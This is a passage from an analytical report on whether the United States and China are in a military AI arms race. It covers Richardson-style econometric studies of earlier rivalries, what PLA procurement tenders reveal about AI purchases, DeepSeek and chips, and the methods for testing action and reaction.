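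However, Smith and colleagues found only two changes in the level of Greek spending in forty years and four in Turkish spending, so their test could easily have missed a moderate reaction. Both countries moved to the high level in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus. Smith and colleagues treat Cyprus as a shock that hit both countries. But Greece was presumably responding to Turkey that year, even if it was responding to the invasion rather than to Turkish military spending.

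Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, returned to the regression approach with newer statistical methods. They found some cointegration, or long-run connection, between the two countries' spending, but not the kind Richardson's model requires, in which each country builds more because the other has more.

### India and Pakistan

The best evidence for the model came from India and Pakistan. Smith reports that their military spending in constant dollars from 1962 to 1997 looked more like a stable process of action and reaction than other cases did. The relation seemed to break down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

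Nuclear weapons could explain the break, since they may change how much safety a country gets for its money. If Pakistan could deter India with a small arsenal, it would have less need to respond to each increase in Indian spending. But the cause of a single break is hard to establish, and the new pattern had not lasted long when researchers first examined it.

Yildirim and Ocal (2006), in *Arms Race and Economic Growth*, used a longer period, from 1949 to 2003, and found that each country's spending helped to predict the other's. This doesn't contradict the break, because only six of their fifty-five years came after 1997. A test over the whole period gives something like an average, so the earlier decades would dominate the result, and it can be positive even if the reaction has stopped.

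Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, concluded that the strength of a country's reaction to its rival is unlikely to stay constant over time. They added that researchers studying two countries need to take account of the wider strategic context. India, for example, has to consider China as well as Pakistan.

### How the researcher's choices affect the result

A researcher fitting Richardson's model must first decide what x and y stand for. Most use military spending, which, as the Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted in discussing India and Pakistan, is reasonably easy to track and measure consistently. But countries differ in how much military capability they get for their money. Greece and Turkey also received older equipment from other NATO members, so their forces could grow without a matching rise in their budgets. Even when researchers use spending, their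 results can differ depending on which exchange rates they choose and whether they use totals or shares of national output.

The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Smith points out that a and b could measure fatigue, as Richardson thought, or the speed at which a country moves towards the forces it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case. If a test fails, the researcher cannot tell whether the countries were not reacting to each other or one of the added assumptions, such as a one-year reaction time, was wrong.

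The opposite danger is specification search. The model leaves so much open that a researcher can keep changing the measure, the period, the time lags and the other variables until the result confirms what they already believed. Three measures, two periods, two lag lengths and two sets of other variables make 24 versions of the test, and readers may see only one of them.

Dunne and Smith show how much such choices matter. Using data on American military spending and national output from 1950 to 2009, they found that the apparent direction of causation reversed when they changed only the number of previous years used to make the forecasts. With two years, output helped to predict military spending at the usual 5% level of significance, but military spending did not help to predict output. With one year, military spending predicted output, but not the reverse.

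Ron Smith co-wrote several of these studies, so their sceptical conclusions partly reflect one researcher's view. But Majeski and Jones had reached a similar result about twenty years before the work on Greece and Turkey. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) also reports that researchers using various specifications and data sets had found little evidence of clear-cut arms races.

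Some critics object to Richardson's model itself. James Fearon, a political scientist, notes that its states react automatically and never make a decision. Richardson knew this, and said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

Smith replies that the model is still useful because it prompts researchers to ask the right questions. Arms races result from particular human decisions and may not follow general laws, so there may be no model that fits them all. Economists often use Richardson's equations as they use supply and demand curves, to organize their thinking rather than to predict exactly. Anyone who writes down k, l, g and h has to say who is reacting, to what, and what else could have caused the build-up. Much of the research on domestic causes of arming began as an attempt to prove Richardson wrong.

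### A short and badly measured series

There is far less data on military AI than on the rivalries above. If a researcher had ten years of annual AI spending figures for the United States and China, and predicted each year's spending from the previous two years, only eight years would be usable. An equation with two past values for each country, a constant and a trend has six coefficients to estimate. Adding national output and a measure of progress in commercial AI, again with two past values each, would bring the total to ten coefficients, which cannot be estimated from eight observations.

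With eight pairs of yearly changes, even a simple comparison would detect only a very strong link. The correlation must be above about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.31 for forty pairs. Failing to find a link would therefore be weak evidence that neither country was reacting. A significant result would also need caution, because Dunne and Smith warn that small samples and series that wander over time both make the standard tests give significant results too often.

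Monthly data would supply more observations but would not cover a longer period. Two years of monthly tenders could reveal a software buyer's quick response, but not a reaction that takes three years to reach a contract. Pooling data from many countries, another common way to get more observations, would give their average reaction rather than the American or Chinese one. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, question whether it makes sense to speak of an arms race in such data.

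Measurement errors can hide a reaction or make one appear where none exists. If random errors made up half of the variation in the recorded American figures, a simple regression would estimate the Chinese reaction at about half its true size. Other errors are systematic. If both armed forces began to label existing software projects as AI when the term became fashionable, both countries' figures would rise together even if neither had bought anything new.

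Total spending may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a 2007 chapter, Dunne and Smith observe that researchers have concentrated on races in which both sides build more of the same thing, because these are easier to estimate, and that contests over quality or between unlike weapons may matter more. Smith's example is the contest between castle builders and the makers of siege equipment. For military AI, x might be American drones and y Chinese systems for jamming them. A researcher could then look, as in the worked case, for a rise or fall in one side's programme that had nothing to do with the other. For instance, if a budget deadlock in Congress delayed the American drones and the PLA knew of the delay, some of its orders for jammers should be smaller or later than planned if China is reacting to the American programme.

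## What do Chinese military tenders for AI contain?

The most detailed public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from tenders, whereas most research on earlier arms races relied on annual budgets. Several groups have collected these tenders, but their totals differ widely because they searched in different ways.

### The procurement platform

The PLA opened a procurement website in October 2005 to publicize its purchases and connect military buyers with suppliers (Ma, *Military opens material procurement website*, 2005). The PLA's platform now carries about 25,000 notices a day, few of which concern AI, according to Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington defence policy think tank. The defence ministry also has an app that carries business notices, suppliers' credit records and notices of punishment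 (Defense Mirror, *Chinese MoD Launches App For Defence Procurement*).

The buyers include military units, academies and research laboratories, and commercial agents handle some of their purchases. The PLA dropped one agent, which had been buying for its Strategic Support Force, because the company had sent information by email and WeChat and kept confidential documents on unprotected computers (South China Morning Post, *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*).

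The PLA publishes a surprising amount given this concern for secrecy. Probasco and colleagues think it does so partly to reach commercial companies that have not worked for the military before. But the public notices cover only part of the market. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that doing well on a public contract may give a company access to others that the PLA offers by invitation or to a single supplier.

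### From a planned purchase to an award

One purchase can produce several documents. A unit may disclose that it intends to buy something, then publish an open tender or a request for quotations, and later announce the winner. Probasco and colleagues use "request for proposal" for any document published before the award, so their 9,000 requests may cover fewer than 9,000 projects.

A request describes what the system must do and often sets a delivery deadline. It may also restrict who can bid, and many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were open only to companies that had operated for at least three years. An award notice gives less technical detail but often lists the contract's value and the competing bids.

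Researchers have followed a few purchases from one stage to the next. In November 2024, a body that was probably part of the PLA sought a generative AI system to search online data for "early signs and related signals" of infectious disease. It wanted a large model, with separate modules to gather information about outbreaks, combine data and issue warnings. Zhongke Wenge, a Beijing company, ranked first in the results published the following month. Haver (2025) describes the tender in *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the intelligence company Recorded Future, but could not establish who issued it.

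A tender can also request a long list of ordinary equipment. One buyer wanted more than 1,000 cameras, including "wearable pinhole" models, along with over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of smart translation glasses for a security system. In August 2025, another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, pick out key information, answer questions and handle "flight path analysis, and image comparison analysis". *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, quotes this request.

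### How researchers chose the documents

The two biggest collections of AI tenders come from CSET. Probasco and colleagues studied requests, and McFaul and colleagues studied award notices. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on the database of a company that sells information about Chinese businesses. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 story, which The Jerusalem Post and the Taipei Times carried.

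| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023 and 2024 | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | Keywords, then a language model |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2023 and 2024 | 2,857 AI-related award notices | Keywords, then a language model |
| Datenna | From 2020 | 1,617 notices | Either of two words in the title |
| Haver | Mostly late 2023 to May 2025 | Hundreds of likely references to generative AI | Analysts' judgement of each reference |
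| Cheung and Lau | About six months of 2025 | Dozens of notices that specify DeepSeek | Not explained |
| Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | 2025 | A dozen tenders that indicate DeepSeek | Not explained |

CSET found more than five times as many documents in two years as Datenna found from 2020 onwards, probably mainly because they used different search methods. Datenna looked for two Chinese words in the titles of notices, which it translates as "smart" and "intelligence". That search picks up "smart" buildings and access gates that may contain little AI, and misses AI projects with plain titles. For example, Haver found a request from April 2025 for "internet data collection and analysis services". The title contains neither of Datenna's words, but the buyer wanted a large model to analyse the data, answer questions and write reports.

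CSET's researchers looked beyond titles, searching for a list of AI terms and then using a language model to classify each document as about AI or not. For the requests, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which also translated the documents and extracted the main details. They checked some of the translations and details by hand.

Even a fairly accurate model can inflate a total when most of the documents it classifies are irrelevant. Suppose a keyword search finds 50,000 notices, of which 8,000 concern AI. If the model correctly labels all 8,000 but also labels 5% of the others as AI, it will add 2,100 false ones, and about a fifth of the final collection will have nothing to do with AI. The actual error rate may be much lower. Such errors would affect CSET's totals more than its examples, because the researchers read a large share of the requests themselves and compared them with the Chinese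 originals.

The definition of AI matters more. CSET included hardware that could run AI, autonomous vehicles, and the collection and labelling of data, but excluded medical systems. Probasco and colleagues kept some requests that never mentioned AI, such as those for ocean data, because the buyer could use AI on the data later. They also found it hard to classify the requests about tracking satellites, because these were short and "algorithm" could have meant either AI or ordinary orbital mathematics.

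Haver had a similar problem with "large model", the usual Chinese term for systems such as ChatGPT, because some large models don't generate anything. Haver therefore counted a reference as generative AI only when other information confirmed it. That left three likely purchases of generative AI for intelligence work and fifteen that were plausible but unconfirmed. One of the three was the disease warning system. Probasco and colleagues appear to have found it too, since they quote the same phrase from a request for such a system, but they put it under digital surveillance rather than intelligence.

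The collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some tenders more than once. Reuters also saw Cheung and Lau's study before publication, and some of the dozen DeepSeek tenders in its own report may be among the dozens in theirs, though Reuters could not verify all the notices they used.

Nobody has a reliable total to compare these counts with. Datenna says its database holds more than 850,000 military procurement records, but at 25,000 notices a day, the PLA's platform would publish that many in 34 days. Either the daily figure includes many kinds of notice that Datenna leaves out, or Datenna has only a small fraction of the notices. Until someone resolves this, it will be unclear what share of PLA purchases involves AI and whether that share is rising.

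Other researchers would find it hard to repeat the work. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual requests, because the originals are offline and the material is sensitive, but they invite readers to contact them about sources. Recorded Future does not share its source documents either. Datenna sells access to its data, which gives it a commercial reason to make the material look important. It also warns that its report may contain inaccuracies.

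### What the PLA asked for

Probasco and colleagues focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They mostly left requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later studies. Their report therefore contains little about drones, even though the 9,000 documents include many requests for autonomous systems. They found no requests for major weapons.

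Several of the command systems were meant to follow world events. One buyer wanted "trend prediction for certain types of events", based on the time, place and circumstances of earlier ones. Another buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most targeting requests were for help finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for software to assess damage after a strike.

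For use at sea, the PLA sought software to recognize underwater objects from sonar data and to produce three-dimensional images of small ones. It also wanted forecasts of tides, currents, waves and fog, and models of normal shipping traffic. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that such tools could serve research or routine safety, but assume a military purpose because the PLA requested them. They interpret many of the requests as efforts to find American ships and submarines, but none of the requests they quote names an American vessel, so they must be relying partly on what they know about the PLA's missions.

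The most explicit requests concern deception. One buyer wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Users could draw on this "fake sample library" to replace faces in a video or generate scenes with synthetic voices. Another buyer wanted four models to detect deepfakes and three datasets to test them on. Other requests were for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, which suggests an audience inside China.

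Much of the surveillance technology also seems to be for use within China, and perhaps on the PLA's own staff. One request was for a tool to search data from the payment services WeChat and Alipay for signs that a phone's owner had been gambling. Others were for cameras, number plate readers and fingerprint scanners for military bases. The PLA also wanted rapid translation of Ukrainian documents, and a tool to test encryption methods, including one the Japanese government used until 2013.

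Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests for each task. Many documents covered several tasks, and others were too vague to classify. They based their statement that the PLA emphasized the sea and space on a concentration they noticed while reading. Another reader could weigh the same documents differently.

### Requests that name a language model

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. Haver found the company's name in PLA and defence industry procurement documents from February 2025 onwards, and by late May had seen more than 150 references. Most were in documents published between March and May. Some documents contain several references, so the number of purchases is lower.

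Haver's figure is much higher than the dozens of notices that Cheung and Lau found or the dozen that Reuters saw, partly because Haver counted mentions rather than documents and included defence companies as well as the PLA. The periods also differ, as Haver's count ended in May, while Cheung and Lau's six months ran up to October. But all three found that DeepSeek was prominent. Reuters saw only one tender that named Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Haver found far fewer references to Qwen and to ChatGLM, from the company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, than to DeepSeek.

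The PLA was interested in commercial models before DeepSeek became famous. An October 2024 notice called for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network. A November 2026 report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites the notice. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the report's procurement records.

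A research institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC may also have wanted to use an American company's models. In August 2024, it sought tools to prepare documents for a model used in scientific intelligence. One tool had to work with an "OpenAI interface", and Haver infers from this that the institute probably wanted to use OpenAI's technology. But many other companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the phrase may refer only to compatibility.

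More recent notices name a wider range of models. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May, it invited comments on a project to build software and AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks). The notice listed four families of models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all of which had to work on an internal military network with no internet connection. A July notice specified DeepSeek or Qwen for a medical system that would help write patients' records and assist with clinical decisions. CSET's definition would have excluded this notice.

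Contractors can meet the requirement to work offline by downloading one of these models and installing it on a military computer, without DeepSeek or Alibaba taking part. A tender that names DeepSeek is therefore evidence that a unit wanted the model, but not that DeepSeek bid for the contract or knew about it.

McFaul and Bresnick quote some of the requests with the clearest military purpose. One buyer wanted a DeepSeek model for a system to control a group of uncrewed vehicles. Another wanted one for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range, a network on which staff can practise attacks and defence. The range had to connect to DeepSeek and other large models and be capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that contains the same two phrases. This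 notice could be for a second cyber range or another stage of the same purchase, so a count of notices might include one purchase twice.

These examples come from people arguing for particular policies. McFaul and Bresnick argue for limits on China's access to American computing power, and the committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. These requests are good evidence that some PLA units want language models for cyber attack or propaganda, but they don't show how common such requests are. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick promised a fuller CSET study of the PLA's language model purchases, which might show this. It does not seem to have been published by early December.

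### Requests for chips

Some buyers also specify the hardware. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls. McFaul and Bresnick report that the laboratory wanted the chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models on how objects appear in radio and infrared signals. In July 2024, a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required that the supplier be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

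McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests like these between 2023 and 2026. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers a separate collection of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a particular chip. Nearly half of the requests for particular models were for Nvidia's A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

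Datenna found no significant fall in the number of AI chips military buyers acquired after Washington tightened its controls in 2022. However, Datenna counts programmable chips as AI chips, and engineers also use these for many other purposes, such as processing radar signals. Purchases of the chips that matter most for large models could therefore have fallen even if the total stayed steady.

Many PLA notices require Chinese technology. Cheung told Reuters that during 2025 the PLA increasingly used contractors that claimed to rely only on Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips in the documents it reviewed but could not confirm the shift. McFaul and Bresnick say the documents they studied cannot show how much American hardware the PLA really uses.

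### Money and winners

Most of the awards are for small sums. Of the 2,857 award notices that McFaul and colleagues collected, 2,090 included a value. These totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, while China's annual military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars. Probasco and colleagues take the low budgets and short deadlines as signs that the PLA is testing many ideas and does not expect all of them to work.

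The number of awards rose during the period, but the size of the increase is slightly unclear because McFaul and colleagues lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023. They compared the rest of that year with the same months of 2024. The count rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20%, although they report it as 16%. The total value rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Two partial years are not enough to establish a trend, and part of the rise could have come from buyers publishing more of their awards or using AI terms more often.

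Of the 3,789 organizations that bid for at least one contract, 1,560 won one. McFaul and colleagues then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, where known, and examined the 338 suppliers that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were what they call nontraditional vendors, companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were less than fifteen years old. The researchers relied on what companies disclosed, so some of these vendors probably have informal or hidden links to the state.

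Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions among the 338. But eleven of the fifteen biggest individual suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. The three state-owned companies with the most contracts were the conglomerates CETC, CASC and NORINCO.

Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, concludes from these and other findings that private companies "are doing most of the delivering". CSET's figures do not support a claim that strong, because the 764 contracts equal about 27% of all the award notices and the researchers did not classify the many organizations that won only once. Cheung and Lau provide better evidence for a narrower claim. They found that private companies won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek.

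### Delivery and use

Suppliers that win contracts may not deliver what they promised. Cheung and Lau identify Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with clearance for secret projects, as the winner of one of the largest DeepSeek contracts. In February 2026, the PLA announced on its platform that the company had submitted false documents in a bid and could not sell to any part of the military for a year. Sun, who describes the case, argues that contract counts are a poor measure of what the PLA can do. The case suggests that the PLA has trouble checking what bidders tell it, but the penalty concerned bidding documents and is not evidence that the company's DeepSeek systems failed.

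Researchers usually cannot trace a project much beyond the tender. In November 2024, for example, the PLA sought robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them. Probasco and colleagues do not know which requests led to working systems or whether units adopted them. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

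The limited evidence of use comes mainly from outside the tenders. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research. Cheung and Lau cite his remark but describe the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek as at an early stage. TRS, a Chinese software company, has reportedly supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. Haver thinks this evidence makes it likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence, but warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

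## Can the tenders show a reaction to American moves?

Probasco and colleagues found an emphasis on AI that would "counter perceived U.S. military advantages", especially at sea and in space. This is the best evidence in the tenders that China is reacting to the United States, but the reaction would be to American ships, submarines and satellites rather than to American AI.

### Finding submarines and satellites

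The link to the United States comes mostly from the researchers, who write that the number of requests about underwater detection "seemed to echo" what they already knew of China's wish to counter American submarines. The requests are consistent with that belief, but they would be stronger evidence for it if a navy with no American rival would not have made the same requests.

A navy that was not reacting to American moves would still have issued some of these tenders. Water temperature and salinity affect how sound travels, so forecasting them helps a navy communicate with its own submarines and find other countries'. Better homing for torpedoes is useful against any enemy. Still, American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. They probably affect how hard the PLA looks for submarines, though nobody has measured by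 how much.

The finding also combines 2023 and 2024 into one total, so it cannot show whether anything changed during those years. A reaction to a particular American move should appear as a change after that move, such as more requests or different ones.

Requests for software that helps commanders make decisions have other plausible causes. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want such software partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement, which is a domestic motive. They also point to similar systems in the United States, Israel and Ukraine, which is what the technological explanation predicts.

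### Whether any tender mentions American military AI

None of the tenders quoted in the main published studies mentions an American military AI system. A few are for things that might be useful against one. For example, one buyer wanted cameras that could spot people and small drones more than three kilometres away, and others wanted to track drone swarms or detect deepfakes. But the PLA could use the cameras and tracking systems against Taiwanese drones, or a hobbyist's drone over a base, as easily as against American ones.

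Another buyer wanted AI to combine written sources on subjects such as technological trends and foreign laboratories' research. This could help the PLA learn about American military AI, but seeking information about a rival's work is not in itself a reaction to it.

American AI appears more often as something the PLA wants to use. Besides the requests for Nvidia chips, Haver's report for Recorded Future (2025) describes several patent applications that involve American models. In June 2024, a PLA research institute discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to help build datasets of political and economic events. In October, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed a system that drew on Meta's Llama 2 to process satellite images. These applications suggest that commercial American AI influenced Chinese military research, but they would look much the same if the American military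 had ignored LLMs.

The lack of any reference to American military AI is only weak evidence against a reaction. A buyer has to tell bidders what the software must do, but not why the PLA wants it, and the reason may be secret. CSET's researchers could learn more by checking whether the Chinese text of any of the 9,000 requests names American programmes, such as Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. Even a few mentions would be better evidence of a reaction to American AI than many more requests for sonar software.

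Some people in the PLA knew about American programmes. Haver cites a May 2024 article by a PLA researcher on the American military's experiments with generative AI, including a project that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit reportedly began in May 2023. But nobody has connected the article to a purchase.

### DeepSeek's release and American adoption

Language models offer a better test than sonar because the possible causes have known dates. One explanation for the PLA's interest in 2025 is DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out on 20 January. Anyone could download it, and Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers credited DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on less powerful Chinese chips. The other explanation is that the PLA saw the American military adopting language models and did not want to fall behind. The American steps include the 2023 project and the Pentagon's contracts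 with leading AI companies in June and July 2025.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the monthly number of PLA tenders that request a language model.

| Period or comparison | If R1 caused the rise | If American military adoption caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | No effect yet, though earlier models may have caused some growth | Growth in the months after each American step |
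| February to May 2025 | A clear jump | No particular reason for a jump |
| After July 2025 | More growth as use spreads, with no break linked to the Pentagon's contracts | A further jump some months after the contracts |
| Chinese police, courts and local governments | A jump at about the same time as the PLA's | Little change |

The known dates suggest that R1 prompted the PLA's rush to DeepSeek, because the earliest mentions that Recorded Future found date from February 2025. The Pentagon's contracts came later, so they cannot have started the rush unless the PLA knew about them months in advance. The PLA could still have been responding to earlier American steps, but these do not explain why the mentions began in February 2025.

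Civilian adoption also fits R1, since court clerks and helpline managers had no reason to respond to the Pentagon. The Communist Party promoted DeepSeek heavily after January 2025, according to *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Users soon applied its models to customer helplines, surveillance footage and drafts of minor court opinions. Cheung and Lau found that police were trying DeepSeek for combining case data and writing incident reports.

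However, tenders that mention DeepSeek can increase without any increase in tenders for language models. Suppose the PLA published 30 requests for language models every month, and after January 2025 buyers began to name DeepSeek in 20 of them. Mentions of DeepSeek would rise from zero to 20 a month even though demand for language models had not changed. Something like this may have happened, because PLA and defence industry buyers were already asking for language models in the second half of 2024.

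Recorded Future found that likely references to generative AI in procurement records mostly date from late 2023 onwards. This earlier growth has the same two possible causes. It began about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Chinese companies were releasing their own models, and about six months after the Defense Innovation Unit's project reportedly began.

Some of the increase in early 2025 may be seasonal. Chinese New Year fell on 29 January, nine days after the release of R1. Offices close for the holiday, so the PLA probably publishes fewer notices around then and more in March, whatever AI companies do. Researchers would need figures for the same months of earlier years to remove this effect.

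### Where the published collections begin and end

CSET's published collections end on 31 December 2024, about three weeks before R1 was released. They cover two years in which the American military was trying out language models, but Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests for each kind of AI, so readers cannot tell from their report whether requests for language models rose after a particular American step.

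Cheung and Lau studied about six months ending in October 2025, starting roughly three months after R1's release, so they have no baseline from before it. The period does include the Pentagon's contracts, but Cheung and Lau published no monthly counts. In a summary of their study carried by the Taipei Times, Reuters wrote that notices related to DeepSeek "accelerated" during the year. New technology often spreads slowly at first and then faster, so this could have happened without the contracts.

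Joining the two collections would not solve the problem, because CSET looked for AI of every kind, while Cheung and Lau looked for DeepSeek. A combined chart would fall from hundreds of notices a month to a handful where the search rules changed. Haver's search covers the periods before and after January 2025, but it counted mentions rather than purchases and gave no monthly figures.

CSET is in the best position to improve on this, because by April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick were quoting documents from the past three years. It could count the requests for language models in each month from January 2023. The figures for 2023 and 2024 would be especially useful for testing American influence, because R1 had not yet been released.

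### A before-and-after test of the 2022 chip controls

Datenna used something close to an event study to find that the PLA's purchases of AI chips did not fall significantly after Washington introduced export controls in autumn 2022. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100.

The comparison has a date and an outcome, but Datenna's summary gives no estimate of what the PLA would have bought without the controls. Suppose buyers published 20 notices a month for AI chips before the controls, and without them growing demand would have raised this to 40 a month after a year. If buyers were still publishing 20 a month by then, a before-and-after comparison would find no decrease, even though the controls had cut the number to half of what it would have been.

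Demand was probably growing. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the main controls, and increased demand for AI chips everywhere. The overlap in timing could hide a real effect of the controls.

The controls also took effect in stages. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington did not restrict it until October 2023. Datenna cites tenders from 2022 and 2023, when many Chinese buyers could still legally replace the A100 with the A800, which was nearly as good, so a fall might have appeared only later.

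Because tenders record what buyers want, they may not show that export controls have limited what buyers can get. A shortage could even increase the number of tenders if buyers who failed to find a supplier advertised again. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) found from WireScreen's procurement records that the controls had caused "friction and shortages" without ending the PLA's access.

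Buyers seem to have changed how they obtained the chips. Costello reports that they relied increasingly on intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. In the records, American chips were also frequently disguised inside servers described as Chinese. These purchases would be missing from a count of notices that name Nvidia. Counting all AI chips would not reveal the change in method.

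This change may be the clearest reaction to an American move in the procurement records. Buyers would have had much less need for shell companies if they could order the chips openly. The disguised servers are weaker evidence. Beijing was pressing organizations to buy Chinese technology, so a supplier might relabel a server to satisfy Beijing's rules rather than to evade Washington's.

The controls may also have helped DeepSeek. According to Cheung and Lau, part of its appeal to the PLA is that it reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, which matters more when the main foreign supplier restricts its sales. If so, the PLA chose DeepSeek over other models partly in reaction to American trade policy. Its wish for a language model could still have had other causes.

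### Changes in what outsiders can see

The number of public tenders can change even when what the PLA buys does not. Classified purchases are missing from every collection of tenders, and they may be the ones most likely to be made in response to American AI. The PLA could even react to an American announcement by classifying more of its work. The number of public tenders would then fall, and a researcher who relied on them would probably conclude that China had not reacted.

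Some dealings between the PLA and AI companies may never produce a tender. IANS reports that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited the headquarters of the AI company Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026. Two US House committees concluded with "moderate confidence" that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not report what the visitors discussed.

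Keyword searches have another weakness, because buyers' terms change with fashion. A unit that wanted software to answer questions might have asked for "intelligent search" in 2022 and a "large model" in 2025. A search for "large model" would count the later request as new demand, even though only the name had changed. CSET helps to address this by using a language model to read each document, but the model cannot recognize AI in a notice that gives no sign of it.

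Notices also disappear from the web, which can create a false trend. Suppose the PLA publishes 100 AI notices every month, and 5% of those still online vanish each month. A researcher who collects the notices on a single day will find 95 of those published a month earlier but only 54 of those published a year earlier. The PLA's interest in AI will seem to have grown by about three-quarters in eleven months, even though it published the same number of notices each month. Researchers who save notices as they appear avoid this problem.

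Other researchers would need CSET's help to sort the requests by month or search them for mentions of American programmes, because the requests that Probasco and colleagues used are offline and uncited.

Beijing's attitude to publicity may have changed too. FDD notes that the Party had tried to censor reports that the PLA used Ernie, an earlier model from Baidu, but was open about the PLA's use of DeepSeek. If procurement offices followed the same policy, some purchases of language models before 2025 would be missing from the public tenders, and part of the later rise would come from greater openness.

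### A test that could count against reaction

A workable test would start with the monthly count of PLA projects that request a language model, divided by the number of all notices on the platform that month. Using a share removes much of the effect of holidays and of the platform's growth. Researchers should count each project once, save notices within a few days of publication and apply the same rules to every month. They should classify projects without seeing the dates, and by what the software must do rather than by the words in the title.

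Before they look at the counts, the researchers should then list the American events they will test. The list might include contracts with AI companies and announcements that the American military has put a language model into general use. For each event, they should use the date when outsiders could first have learned of it and say how long they will wait for a response. Six months would be reasonable, since many PLA buyers want delivery within three to six months. A second list should contain important AI model releases, including R1.

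A civilian series would show what to expect without a military reaction. Chinese local governments also publish tenders, and they buy language models for work such as answering residents' questions. If their demand rises because the models have improved or the Party has promoted them, the PLA's should rise for the same reason. The expected PLA share after an American event is:

Expected share = PLA share before × (local-government share after ÷ local-government share before)

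For example, suppose the PLA's share rises from 4 to 14 per 100,000 notices after an American event, while the local governments' share rises from 20 to 50. The local governments' share is now 2.5 times as large, so we would expect the PLA's share to rise to 10 even without a reaction. The remaining 4 per 100,000 might be a reaction. If the PLA's share had risen only to 10, there would be no sign of one.

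The comparison works only if the two shares moved together in the months before the event. Like other placebo tests, it could also hide a reaction if alarmed Chinese leaders told every part of the state to adopt language models. Researchers can check for this by comparing tasks within the PLA, because a reaction to an American targeting system should affect requests for targeting software more than requests for help with medical records.

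Researchers should also calculate how small a reaction the test could detect. At 25,000 notices a day, a share of 4 per 100,000 is about 30 projects a month, or 180 in six months. Random variation could move that total up or down by 27, so the test might miss any rise smaller than about 15%. With only five projects a month, it might miss a rise of more than a third. Running the same test on randomly chosen months would show how often a "reaction" appears without an American move.

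The result would count against reaction if, after the American events, the PLA's share rose no faster than the local governments' share and its requests for the matching military tasks rose no faster than its other requests. If both shares also jumped after releases such as R1, better models would be the more likely cause. A slow or secret reaction would still be possible, but it would no longer be reasonable to believe that the PLA was quickly answering American announcements with public tenders, at least on a scale the test could detect.

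## What can budgets show?

If one country stepped up a whole military AI programme because of the other, the change should appear in its budget as well as in its tenders. The United States publishes enough detail to look for such a change, although its budget categories shift from year to year. China publishes very little, so budgets are much more useful for studying whether the United States reacts to China than the reverse.

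### What each country publishes

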